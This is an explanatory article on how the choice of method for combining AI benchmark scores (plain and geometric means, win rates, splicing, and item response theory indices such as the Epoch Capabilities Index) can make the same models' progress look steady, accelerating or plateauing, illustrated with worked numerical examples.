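# How the method of combining benchmarks changes conclusions about AI capability trends

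## What has to be decided before many benchmark scores become one trend?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a model's result is usually reported as the percentage of tasks it solves. GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school arithmetic word problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains bugs in real software for a model to fix. No single benchmark stays informative for long, so to track how fast AI is improving, people combine many benchmarks into one number per model and plot that number against release dates. Claims that progress is speeding up, holding steady or stalling are usually based on such a plot.

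There are four main ways to combine benchmark scores. An average takes the mean of a model's percentage scores. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together on one scale. Elo-style ratings, from chess, turn the results of pairwise comparisons into scores. A time horizon expresses ability as a length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human. All four require judgement, and different choices can make the same models appear to improve at a steady, accelerating or slowing rate.

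### What a single score covers

A benchmark score is the proportion of tasks a model gets right. In February 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, published *New Report*, which distinguishes two ways to read that score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of questions like them. A trend in AI capability is meant to describe generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are themselves a sample, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

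A benchmark score is also informative only in its middle range. GPT and GPT-2, two early language models, would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that scores at the bottom of the scale can hide differences in capability. Scores near the top hide them just as much. Models now pass through the middle range quickly. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, a benchmark usually takes one to three years to saturate, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them.

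In Epoch's data, a single benchmark can measure only a small part of AI progress. GPT-4, from March 2023, solved 92% of GSM8K but 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a US mathematics competition. In August 2025, GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, solved 91% of Mock AIME and 27% of the first three tiers of FrontierMath. GSM8K scores could rise very little between those two models, and FrontierMath would have measured only the last part of the progress.

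ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, supported model improvements for nearly a decade, as Moritz Hardt recalls in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), benchmarks now last months. It recommends designing new ones so that the best models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Their index compares the spread among the top five models' scores with the expected noise in those scores, so the 29 may include benchmarks on which all the leading models do badly. Of the benchmarks from the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant.

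Combining benchmarks is appealing because it can extend a trend past the ceiling of an easier test. This works if enough models have results on both that test and a harder one, since those models' results link the two.

### The decisions, in order

Turning a table of benchmark scores into a trend line requires six decisions: which tasks to include, which models to test and under what settings, how to rescale the scores, how to combine them, which models count as the frontier, and which curve to fit over time.

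The choice of tasks depends partly on purpose and partly on which scores the later steps can use. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an IRT-based scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 150, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. The index requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out contests with Elo-style scoring, such as WebDev Arena. The selection can noticeably change an individual model's score. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* is meant to show by how much, and Epoch describes a case in which a model's mathematics results fit an ECI of 160 while its results overall give 155. Ho and colleagues say that their collection of 38 benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

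The next decision is which models to include and under what conditions to test them, since test conditions can affect scores as much as a new generation of model. On Mock AIME, Epoch AI recorded 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning and 78% with it. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a reported score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got a mean of 55%, give or take 3 points, and attributes the gap to settings. Changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and steers its attempts) changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, according to the technology news site The Decoder, reporting on Epoch's work. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also found that infrastructure errors caused as many as 6% of tasks to fail in one run of Terminal-Bench 2.0,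 and that most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the tasks.

A constant error of this kind would distort a trend very little, but settings that change along with the models can distort it. If evaluators test last year's model without extended reasoning and this year's with it, the difference between the scores reflects both a better model and a more generous test. It may be reasonable to count the extra reasoning as progress, but that is also a decision. Which models to include is another decision. Epoch AI's *Methodology* admits a model to the ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, which excludes models that the available tests can hardly measure.

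Rescaling scores changes the gaps between models. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing earns 25%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for this in one of its indices by subtracting the guessing rate from the raw score, dividing by the highest attainable score minus the guessing rate, and setting negative results to zero. With a guessing rate of 25% and a maximum of 100%, a raw 40% becomes 20% and a raw 85% becomes 80%, so the gap grows from 45 points to 60. For time horizons, Epoch takes the logarithm before fitting anything, so that each doubling counts as an equal step.

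The rescaled scores then have to be combined into one number by one of the four methods above, none of which is neutral. Hardt compares a collection of benchmarks to an election in which each task votes on the order of the models, and voting theory has no perfect rule for merging such votes. The more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the merged ranking is to irrelevant changes. For example, adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can reorder the models at the top.

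Most published trends leave out the great majority of models. A frontier trend includes only models that, on release, beat every earlier model on the chosen measure. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI drew separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models, using 23 record-setters from a list of well over a hundred models. A small difference in score can determine whether a model is included. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.59 in July 2026 and is not on the frontier because Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.48 six weeks earlier, although their uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely.

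In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI also tried alternatives to counting record-setters: using only the main numbered releases of three large developers, and using the best score available on each day, with and without smoothing between records. The smoothed version guards against making a developer appear to progress faster just because it releases more often. Epoch's broad conclusions held under all of these choices, which suggests that this decision matters less than some of the others.

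The last decision is which curve to fit. Epoch AI compared eight, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and judged them mainly by how well they predicted results up to six months beyond the fitted data. The choice can reverse a forecast. METR, the organisation behind the best-known time-horizon measurements, extrapolates an exponential, which keeps getting steeper. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead combines one component for base models with another for reasoning, and forecasts a plateau in the near future. The evidence for that curve is weak, because the paper checks its fit on the same few models used to estimate it. Epoch's September 2026 analysis used a different measure, the ECI, and found the frontier of reasoning models still advancing along a straight line.

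### Slopes and scales

Acceleration and plateau describe the slope of a trend, which is the amount gained per year. Progress is steady while the slope stays constant, accelerates when the slope increases, and plateaus when the slope falls to nearly zero. If the slope falls but stays well above zero, progress has only slowed. Ho and colleagues test for acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break, estimating the date of the break from the data, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. They count an acceleration if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which they set at 2 for the historical record.

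Such a ratio is meaningful only on some types of scale. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10 because the zero is a convention. Length is a ratio scale. Its zero means no length, so "twice as long" makes sense.

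A benchmark percentage is on a ratio scale when it counts solved tasks, since 80% is twice as many tasks as 40%. But when it is used to measure capability, it gives an order at best, because nothing guarantees that going from 40% to 50% takes as much improvement as going from 90% to 100%. A monotone transformation of the scores would be an equally valid measure of that order, since it keeps the order of the values but may stretch or squeeze the gaps between them. Changing the gaps can turn a straight trend into a curve.

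A claim of acceleration compares slopes, so it needs at least an interval scale, on which equal gaps in score represent equal differences in capability. It does not need a ratio scale, because moving the zero leaves every slope unchanged, and changing the size of the unit multiplies the earlier and later slopes by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Epoch AI claims that the ECI is an interval scale in theory. Its absolute values mean nothing on their own, but a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The equal steps follow from the formula behind the index, and a different formula could space the same models differently. Rankings are more reliable than gaps, at least for single tasks. Hardt reports that rankings of image-recognition models carried over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, while their accuracies did not, even between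 similar datasets.

### Five models and two benchmarks

Epoch and many others use the logistic curve, an S-shaped link between capability and expected score. The curve is almost flat near 0%, where capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty. It is steepest at 50%, where capability equals difficulty, and flattens again towards 100%.

Suppose that capability has a true scale and that five models, A to E, appear one year apart with capabilities of exactly 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Progress is steady by construction, at one unit a year. An easy benchmark has difficulty 1 and a hard one has difficulty 3. On both, the score is the logistic function of twice the gap between capability and difficulty:

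score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (capability − difficulty)))

The factor of 2 is the benchmark's slope, the rate at which its score responds to capability. This is different from the slope of a trend over time. Model C has a capability of 2, which is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty. Multiplying that gap by the slope gives 2, which the logistic function turns into 0.88, a score of 88%. The same model is one unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, so it scores 12% there.

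| Year | Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Gain in points | Hard benchmark | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 12% | – | 0% | – |
| 1 | B | 1 | 50% | 38 | 2% | 2 |
| 2 | C | 2 | 88% | 38 | 12% | 10 |
| 3 | D | 3 | 98% | 10 | 50% | 38 |
| 4 | E | 4 | 100% | 2 | 88% | 38 |

Someone with only the easy benchmark would see yearly gains shrink from 38 points to 2 and conclude that AI had reached a plateau. Someone with only the hard benchmark would see them grow from 2 points to 38 and naturally conclude that progress was accelerating dramatically. Both conclusions are wrong about the slope, even though both benchmarks rank the five models correctly and contain no mistaken scores. The two columns are the same curve, two years apart. Each benchmark takes two years to go from 12% to 88%, which is within Epoch's range for real benchmarks. GPT-4, with 92% on GSM8K and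 1% on Mock AIME, is a more extreme example of Model C's position.

The example is simpler than real data in several ways. Its scores contain no noise or lucky guesses, every model is tested under the same settings, and one number captures everything a model can do. Most importantly, the example includes a column for capability. Real data include only the scores, so analysts have to infer capability from them, in units that may be partly a convention.

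## What does averaging scores do to a trend?

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is to average their scores, without using a statistical model to infer capability. Averaging still involves a judgement about which improvements are equally large, because every formula for an average counts certain gains as equal.

### Five formulas

Suppose a model has scores s₁ to sₙ on n benchmarks, written as fractions between 0 and 1.

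| Average | Formula | Gains that count as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | One percentage point on any benchmark, at any level |
| Weighted mean | w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, with weights that add up to 1 | One point on a benchmark with a weight of 10%, two points on one with a weight of 5% |
| Mean after subtracting the guessing rate | The mean of (sⱼ − gⱼ) / (1 − gⱼ), where gⱼ is the guessing rate on benchmark j | Equal shares of the distance between blind guessing and a perfect score |
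| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | Equal proportional increases, such as 10% to 20% and 40% to 80% |
| Mean win rate | The mean, over benchmarks, of the share of other models that this model beats | Overtaking one more model on any benchmark |

Subtracting the guessing rate also changes each benchmark's weight. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, now archived, adopted this correction in its second version, a maintainer told InfoQ (2024). On the leaderboard, GPQA offers four answer choices, MMLU-Pro offers ten, and MATH asks for a free answer, so each raw point above the guessing rate counts as 1.33 points on GPQA, 1.11 on MMLU-Pro and 1 on MATH. The correction stretches each benchmark's scores evenly, so it doesn't fix the flattening near the top.

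The choice between a plain and a geometric mean matters most for models with uneven abilities. Raschka's (2026) gallery of model designs lists category scores for Mistral Large 4 of 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general knowledge. Their plain mean is 26.1 and their geometric mean is 23.7. Doubling the science score would add 3 points to the plain mean, and doubling the knowledge-work score would add 10. Either change would raise the geometric mean by 19%. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. That would be severe for *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which rates models on ten cognitive domains and gives GPT-5 57% overall despite critical deficits in long-term memory.

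### Averaging the five models

In the five-model example, capability rises by exactly one unit a year, and the two benchmarks have difficulties of 1 and 3. The first column of results below shows the plain mean of each model's two scores. The next two columns show the same mean with only the difficulties changed, and the last column shows the geometric mean of the scores on the original benchmarks.

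| Year | Model | Plain mean, difficulties 1 and 3 | Plain mean, difficulties 2 and 2 | Plain mean, difficulties 1 and 5 | Geometric mean, difficulties 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 6% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| 1 | B | 26% | 12% | 25% | 9% |
| 2 | C | 50% | 50% | 44% | 32% |
| 3 | D | 74% | 88% | 50% | 70% |
| 4 | E | 94% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

With difficulties of 1 and 3, the average rises by 20, 24, 24 and 20 points, close to the steady progress built into the example, because the hard benchmark enters its steep range just as the easy one flattens out. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty produce a burst of progress in the middle years. With difficulties of 1 and 5, yearly gains fall from 19 points to 6 as the models cross the gap between the tests. A sixth model with a capability of 5 would then average 75%, another gain of 19 points. An analyst would see progress slow down and then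 more than triple in speed, which exceeds the doubling that Ho and colleagues use as their threshold for acceleration.

The geometric mean curves the trend even when the benchmarks are well spaced. Its yearly gain grows from 8 points to 38 and then drops to 24, because a low score on the hard benchmark keeps the early models' averages low.

An average score that rises in a straight line is evidence of steady progress only if the tests' difficulties are evenly spread, and the average doesn't show whether they are. Weighting the tests by estimated difficulty would help, but estimating difficulty requires the kind of statistical model that averaging was meant to avoid.

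### Replacing a test and splicing the series

Benchmarks saturate within a few years, so anyone who maintains an average has to replace its components. Suppose an index contains only the easy benchmark, and its publisher switches to the hard one in year 2. Model C scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, so the index falls from 88 to 12 even though no model has lost any capability.

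Splicing is the usual remedy. The publisher runs at least one model on both tests and adjusts the new series, for example by adding a constant or multiplying by a constant, so that the two series agree at the overlap.

| Method | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splice, switch in year 2 | 12 | 50 | 88, then 12 | 50 | 88 |
| Overlap in year 2, add 76 points | 12 | 50 | 88 | 126 | 164 |
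| Overlap in year 2, multiply by 7.4 | 12 | 50 | 88 | 369 | 651 |
| Overlap in year 3, add 48 points | 12 | 50 | 88 | 98 | 136 |

Adding 76 points happens to recover the straight line, because Model C's ability is exactly as far above the easy benchmark's difficulty as it is below the hard one's. Multiplying makes progress appear to speed up more than sevenfold. Waiting a year before the switch makes progress falsely appear to slow for a year.

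Splicing has other drawbacks. The spliced score is no longer a percentage of tasks solved, since it can reach values such as 164%. Errors at the overlap also carry over into every later value. If noise could move Model C's score on the hard benchmark from 9% to 15%, the multiplier could range from 9.8 to 5.9. Publishers tend to replace a test once it has saturated, so models at the overlap often score near the top of the old test and near the bottom of the new one, where neither test separates them well.

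### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a weighted mean that developers and business customers follow closely. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Components and their weights in the whole index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
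| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

These weights determine how much a gain on one benchmark counts relative to a gain on a very different one. CritPt's hard subset has 40 research-level physics problems and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 expert-written questions, but each has a weight of 10%. Solving one more physics problem therefore raises the index as much as answering 25 more of the questions. AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, produces an Elo-style rating instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Within those limits, a gain of 100 rating points always adds 0.75 points to the index.

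The index's components change often. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped three staple benchmarks and contained ten evaluations. By the end of October, none of the ten remained in its original form. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond in September because models had saturated it, and said at the time that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches. Such delays keep scores comparable for longer but leave saturated tests in the average.

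Each revision changes the gaps between models as well as the overall level. In April, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-5.5 at 60, Kimi K2.6 at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52 under version 4.0 (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). In June, it scored them at 55, 43 and 44 under version 4.1. The scores fell by 5, 11 and 8 points, and Kimi and DeepSeek swapped places. Adding a single constant to the new scores therefore can't put the two versions on the same scale. An analyst who matched them on GPT-5.5 would add 5 points, and one who matched them on Kimi would add 11.

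Artificial Analysis evidently does not splice, and joining the published scores gives a strange trend. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led the index with 66, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). Two revisions later, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. The leading score had fallen by 8 points, although Opus 5.5 ranked above Fable 5.1 when both took the version 5.0 tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the top score in November as 65, for Claude Fable 5.2, which is still a point below September's.

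Claims about who is catching up are just as sensitive. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5.0, the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download, though this model's had not yet been released) grew from 3 points to 12. The gap between low and high effort settings of the same model also grew, from 10 points to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

A benchmark revision can widen the gaps between models' scores by removing easy questions. To create CritPt's hard subset, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and 72% of the other 40 scores 84% on the full set and 72% on the subset. If two models both solve all 30, the gap between them is 1.75 times as wide on the subset.

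Measuring a trend within one version avoids these breaks, but it requires running old models on the new tests. By 2 November, 87 models in Raschka's gallery had pages on the Artificial Analysis site, and 15 of them had a total for version 5.0. Cost may be one reason for the missing totals, since evaluating Opus 5.5 on version 4.3.2 cost about $8,700.

The Open LLM Leaderboard had a similar break in June 2024, when version 2 introduced a new set of six benchmarks. Hugging Face titled its announcement *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, acknowledging that the choice of tests controls the slope of the trend.

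A revision can change a trend even if it barely changes the ranking of models, so checking the ranking may not be enough. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark results to adjust AI prices for quality and found that the adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination (test questions that may have been in the training data) hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it moved that rate by 0.49 log points. Zhu's quality measure comes from a statistical model rather than an average, but with either method, the gaps between models can change greatly while their order stays the same.

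### Averaging ranks

Mean win rate ignores the size of the gaps between models' scores. It is the share of other models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged across benchmarks. The main historical example is HELM, Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes HELM's original goal as testing every available model on many scenarios and several metrics, including accuracy, calibration and toxicity. Win rates suit this mixture because the metrics don't have to share a unit. Later HELM leaderboards moved towards ordinary averages, and the Arabic one, for example, reports a mean score.

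Win rates are of little use for measuring progress. In the five-model example, both benchmarks rank the models from A to E, so the win rates are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. These form a straight line, and would still do so if Model E had a capability of 40 instead of 4. The line reflects the number of models released. If three more models appeared between D and E, D's win rate would drop to 43% while E's stayed at 100%, and the last year's gain would look four times as large as each earlier year's.

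Adding a model can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose we score models X and Y on five benchmarks and later add a weaker model, Z.

| Model | Scores on benchmarks 1, 2 and 3 | Scores on benchmarks 4 and 5 | Plain mean | Win rate without Z | Win rate with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% each | 40% each | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 70% each | 50% each | 62% | 40% | 70% |
| Z | 20% each | 45% each | 30% | – | 20% |

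X beats Y on three of five benchmarks and loses to Y on the other two, so X leads on total wins. Then Z is added. Z finishes last on the first three benchmarks, so X and Y each gain a win on all three. On the other two, Z finishes between Y and X, so only Y gains wins. Y now leads by seven wins to six, although neither X nor Y has changed and Z is worse than both on average.

This is the voting problem behind Hardt's comparison of benchmarks to an election. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of merging voters' rankings into one can always meet three reasonable conditions. First, if every voter ranks X above Y, X should rank above Y overall. Second, the overall order of X and Y should depend only on how voters rank those two. Third, no single voter should dictate the result. Mean win rate violates the second condition.

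The plain mean avoids the reversal because it uses the sizes of the scores, so X stays at 64% and Y at 62% whether or not Z is included. But using it means assuming that a point on one benchmark is worth the same as a point on another.

The trade-off between diversity and stability in Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems comes from his 2024 paper with Guanhua Zhang. It arises because a new model can reverse the order of two others only if some benchmarks rank those two differently, and a collection broad enough to represent AI capability in general will contain many such differences. In the example, if X had beaten Y on all five benchmarks, no new model could have put Y ahead on win rate.

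### The case for averages

Plain and weighted means still have advantages. Anyone with the scores and weights can recompute them with a calculator and see which component caused a surprising total. Adding a new model leaves existing scores unchanged, unlike with win rates or most statistical models. Means also require no assumptions about how capability relates to score, so two people with the same table will get the same answer.

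Private test sets or held-out answers now account for 60% of the Artificial Analysis index. This makes the index harder for developers to game, but it also prevents outsiders from reproducing many of the underlying scores.

An average can also estimate how much of a user's work a model can do, if its weights match the mix of tasks in that work. Artificial Analysis publishes indices for individual professions, with weights that depend on how often each capability comes up in real tasks. Agentic knowledge work, for example, makes up 30% of the index for finance and accounting. A rise in such an index means that models have become more useful for that mix of tasks, regardless of how their capability has changed.

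The main objection is to treating an average score as a measure of capability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that aggregate scores can't estimate capability because they depend on both the benchmark and the AI system. Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo language models, advises against averaging across an evaluation suite when presenting results, because an average can hide one dramatically different score. He also suspected, in Interconnects, that the Artificial Analysis index made open models look closer to the frontier than they were, and the wider gap in version 5.0 is consistent with that.

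Artificial Analysis still uses the weighted mean to compare current models, but its charts of data over time now show a separate Progress Index. It introduced this index with version 5.0 and estimates it with item response theory.

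## How does item response theory put models and benchmarks on one scale?

The Progress Index from Artificial Analysis and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) both use item response theory (IRT), which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. A score of 70% on a hard exam may take more ability than 90% on an easy one. Comparing AI models raises the same problem because almost no model has a score on every benchmark. IRT assumes a formula that predicts a model's score from its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the recorded scores.

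### One number per model, one per benchmark

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

expected score = σ(C − D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, the S-shaped curve from the five-model example. To recover C − D from a score, an analyst divides the share of tasks solved by the share failed, which gives the odds, and takes the natural logarithm. Under the Rasch formula, these log-odds equal C − D. A score of 88% gives odds of about 7 to 1 and log-odds of about 2.

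| Model | Easy benchmark | Log-odds | Hard benchmark | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | −2 | 0.2% | −6 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 2% | −4 |
| C | 88% | 2 | 12% | −2 |
| D | 98% | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| E | 99.8% | 6 | 88% | 2 |

In percentage points, scores plateaued on the easy benchmark and accelerated on the hard one, but in log-odds they rise by 2 every year on both, which is the steady progress built into the example. The gap in log-odds between two models is also the same on both benchmarks, because D cancels when one model's log-odds are subtracted from the other's. IRT can therefore compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

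Near 0% or 100%, small differences in score become large differences in log-odds. An increase from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 units, more than a year of progress in this example. If a publisher rounds Model E's 99.8% to 100%, the log-odds become infinite.

### What the slope adds

The Rasch model assumes that scores on every benchmark respond equally fast to capability. The two-parameter version drops that assumption by giving each benchmark its own slope, α:

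expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Ho and colleagues connect the slope to how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can solve one can solve most of the others, so scores rise sharply over a narrow range of capability. If the tasks range widely from easy to hard, scores rise more gradually.

Epoch AI illustrates the difference with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The last row below applies the same formula to an ECI of 174. Claude Fable 5.2 set that record in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

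| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | nearly 100% |

To go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark, a model's log-odds must rise by 2.77, from −1.39 to 1.39. Dividing 2.77 by the benchmark's slope gives the required gain in capability, which is about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimated that the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, they would take about two and a half years to cross this range on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

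When the slopes differ, which benchmark is harder depends on the model's capability. ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model with an ECI of 140 and easier for one at 150. The slopes also change how much each benchmark counts. Near an ECI of 145, one extra point of capability adds about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI separates models better. At 174, an extra point adds 0.7 percentage points on WeirdML and almost nothing on ARC-AGI. The weights in IRT follow from the fitted curves and shift as models improve, whereas in a weighted average the publisher sets them and they apply to every model.

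### Estimating everything from a table with holes

Analysts know none of the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance. They have a table of scores with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark and many empty cells. They ignore the empty cells and fit the formula by choosing all the unknown values at once, so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones.

This works only if some models are tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose evaluators tested models A, B and C on the easy benchmark, and C, D and E on the hard one. Assume for now that the slopes are equal. Model C has log-odds of 2 on the easy benchmark and −2 on the hard one, so the hard benchmark must be 4 units harder, and all five models can be placed on one scale. Using model D as the link instead would give the same result, because its log-odds would be 4 and 0, which also differ by 4. Splicing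 percentages, by contrast, gave a different trend for each choice of overlap.

If no model was tested on both benchmarks, the scores can't determine the distance between the two groups. An analyst could add ten units to the hard benchmark's difficulty and to the capability of every model tested on it, and every predicted score would stay the same. The trend could then contain a jump of any size where one benchmark replaced the other.

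Once each benchmark has its own slope, a single shared model is no longer enough to link them. The table below compares three slopes for the hard benchmark, with the easy benchmark fixed at its true difficulty of 1 and slope of 2, and Model C as the only link.

| Assumed slope of the hard benchmark | Its implied difficulty | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
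| 2 (true value) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

All three rows reproduce the six scores exactly. In the first, the rate of progress doubles after Model C, and in the last it halves. A second shared model would show which row is right. If Model D has also taken the easy benchmark and scored 98%, its capability must be 3 and the slope 2. But this score lies on the flat top of the curve, where a small error in the score greatly changes the capability estimate. If one percentage point of noise had raised Model D's score to 99%, the same calculation would put its capability at 3.3 and yearly progress after Model C at 1.3 units instead of 1, a false acceleration of 30%.

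Real links between benchmarks can be just as thin. In an early version of Epoch AI's published ECI data for GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, five models have scores on both GSM8K and Mock AIME. They scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on Mock AIME. No model has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so within these three benchmarks, the two are linked only through Mock AIME. The full index includes many other benchmarks that strengthen the link. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch keeps saturated tests such as GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande because they extend the index further back in time.

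### Choosing a zero and a unit

Even a complete table of scores can't determine where zero lies on the scale or how large a unit is. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference C − D. Dividing all capabilities and difficulties by 10 while multiplying all slopes by 10 also changes no prediction. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the unit, as Anders Celsius did using the freezing and boiling points of water.

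Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense sentence completion, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting 2.65. The ECI instead fixes that version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and says it may revisit these calibration points.

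GPT-5 at its high setting scores 149.6 in the early ECI data, so one unit on the WinoGrande scale equals about 23 ECI points. This conversion puts GPT-4 at 125.1, close to its score of 125.7 in the ECI data, even though the two fits used different collections of scores.

In principle, changing the anchor only relabels the scale and can't turn a straight trend into a curve. In practice, it can affect the estimates slightly because Ho and colleagues' fit penalizes large values, and what counts as large depends on the unit. They repeated the fit with other anchor benchmarks and also considered anchoring on two models, as the ECI does. The estimated capabilities and difficulties changed very little.

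### The Rosetta Stone estimates

Ho and colleagues fitted the two-parameter formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Fewer than a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score. After fixing the scale's zero and unit, the researchers had 253 numbers to estimate, or about one for every five scores. Epoch ran some of the tests under consistent settings. The other scores came from outside sources whose settings varied, and where a model had several results on the same benchmark, the researchers took the highest. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

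The fit begins with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusts these values to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and recorded scores, plus a penalty on large values, known as regularisation, with a strength of 0.1. The penalty keeps estimates finite when a model scores 0% or 100%. Where data are sparse, the estimates depend partly on the penalty.

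The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores and the formula, not from an assumed growth curve. When Ho and colleagues plotted the capabilities of frontier models from 2023 onwards against their release dates, they found a roughly straight line rising by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's rise is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or 13 ECI points at the conversion above. The ten most capable models lay within about 0.2 units of each other, which is four or five months of progress at this rate.

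Including models from before 2023 lowers the rate to 0.42 units a year (interval 0.37 to 0.46). The two intervals barely overlap, so the choice of starting date matters about as much as the statistical uncertainty in either estimate. Slower progress in the early years would explain the difference, but poor data might too. The extra period adds only about 100 scores from a handful of models, and Ho and colleagues consider their capability estimates much less reliable.

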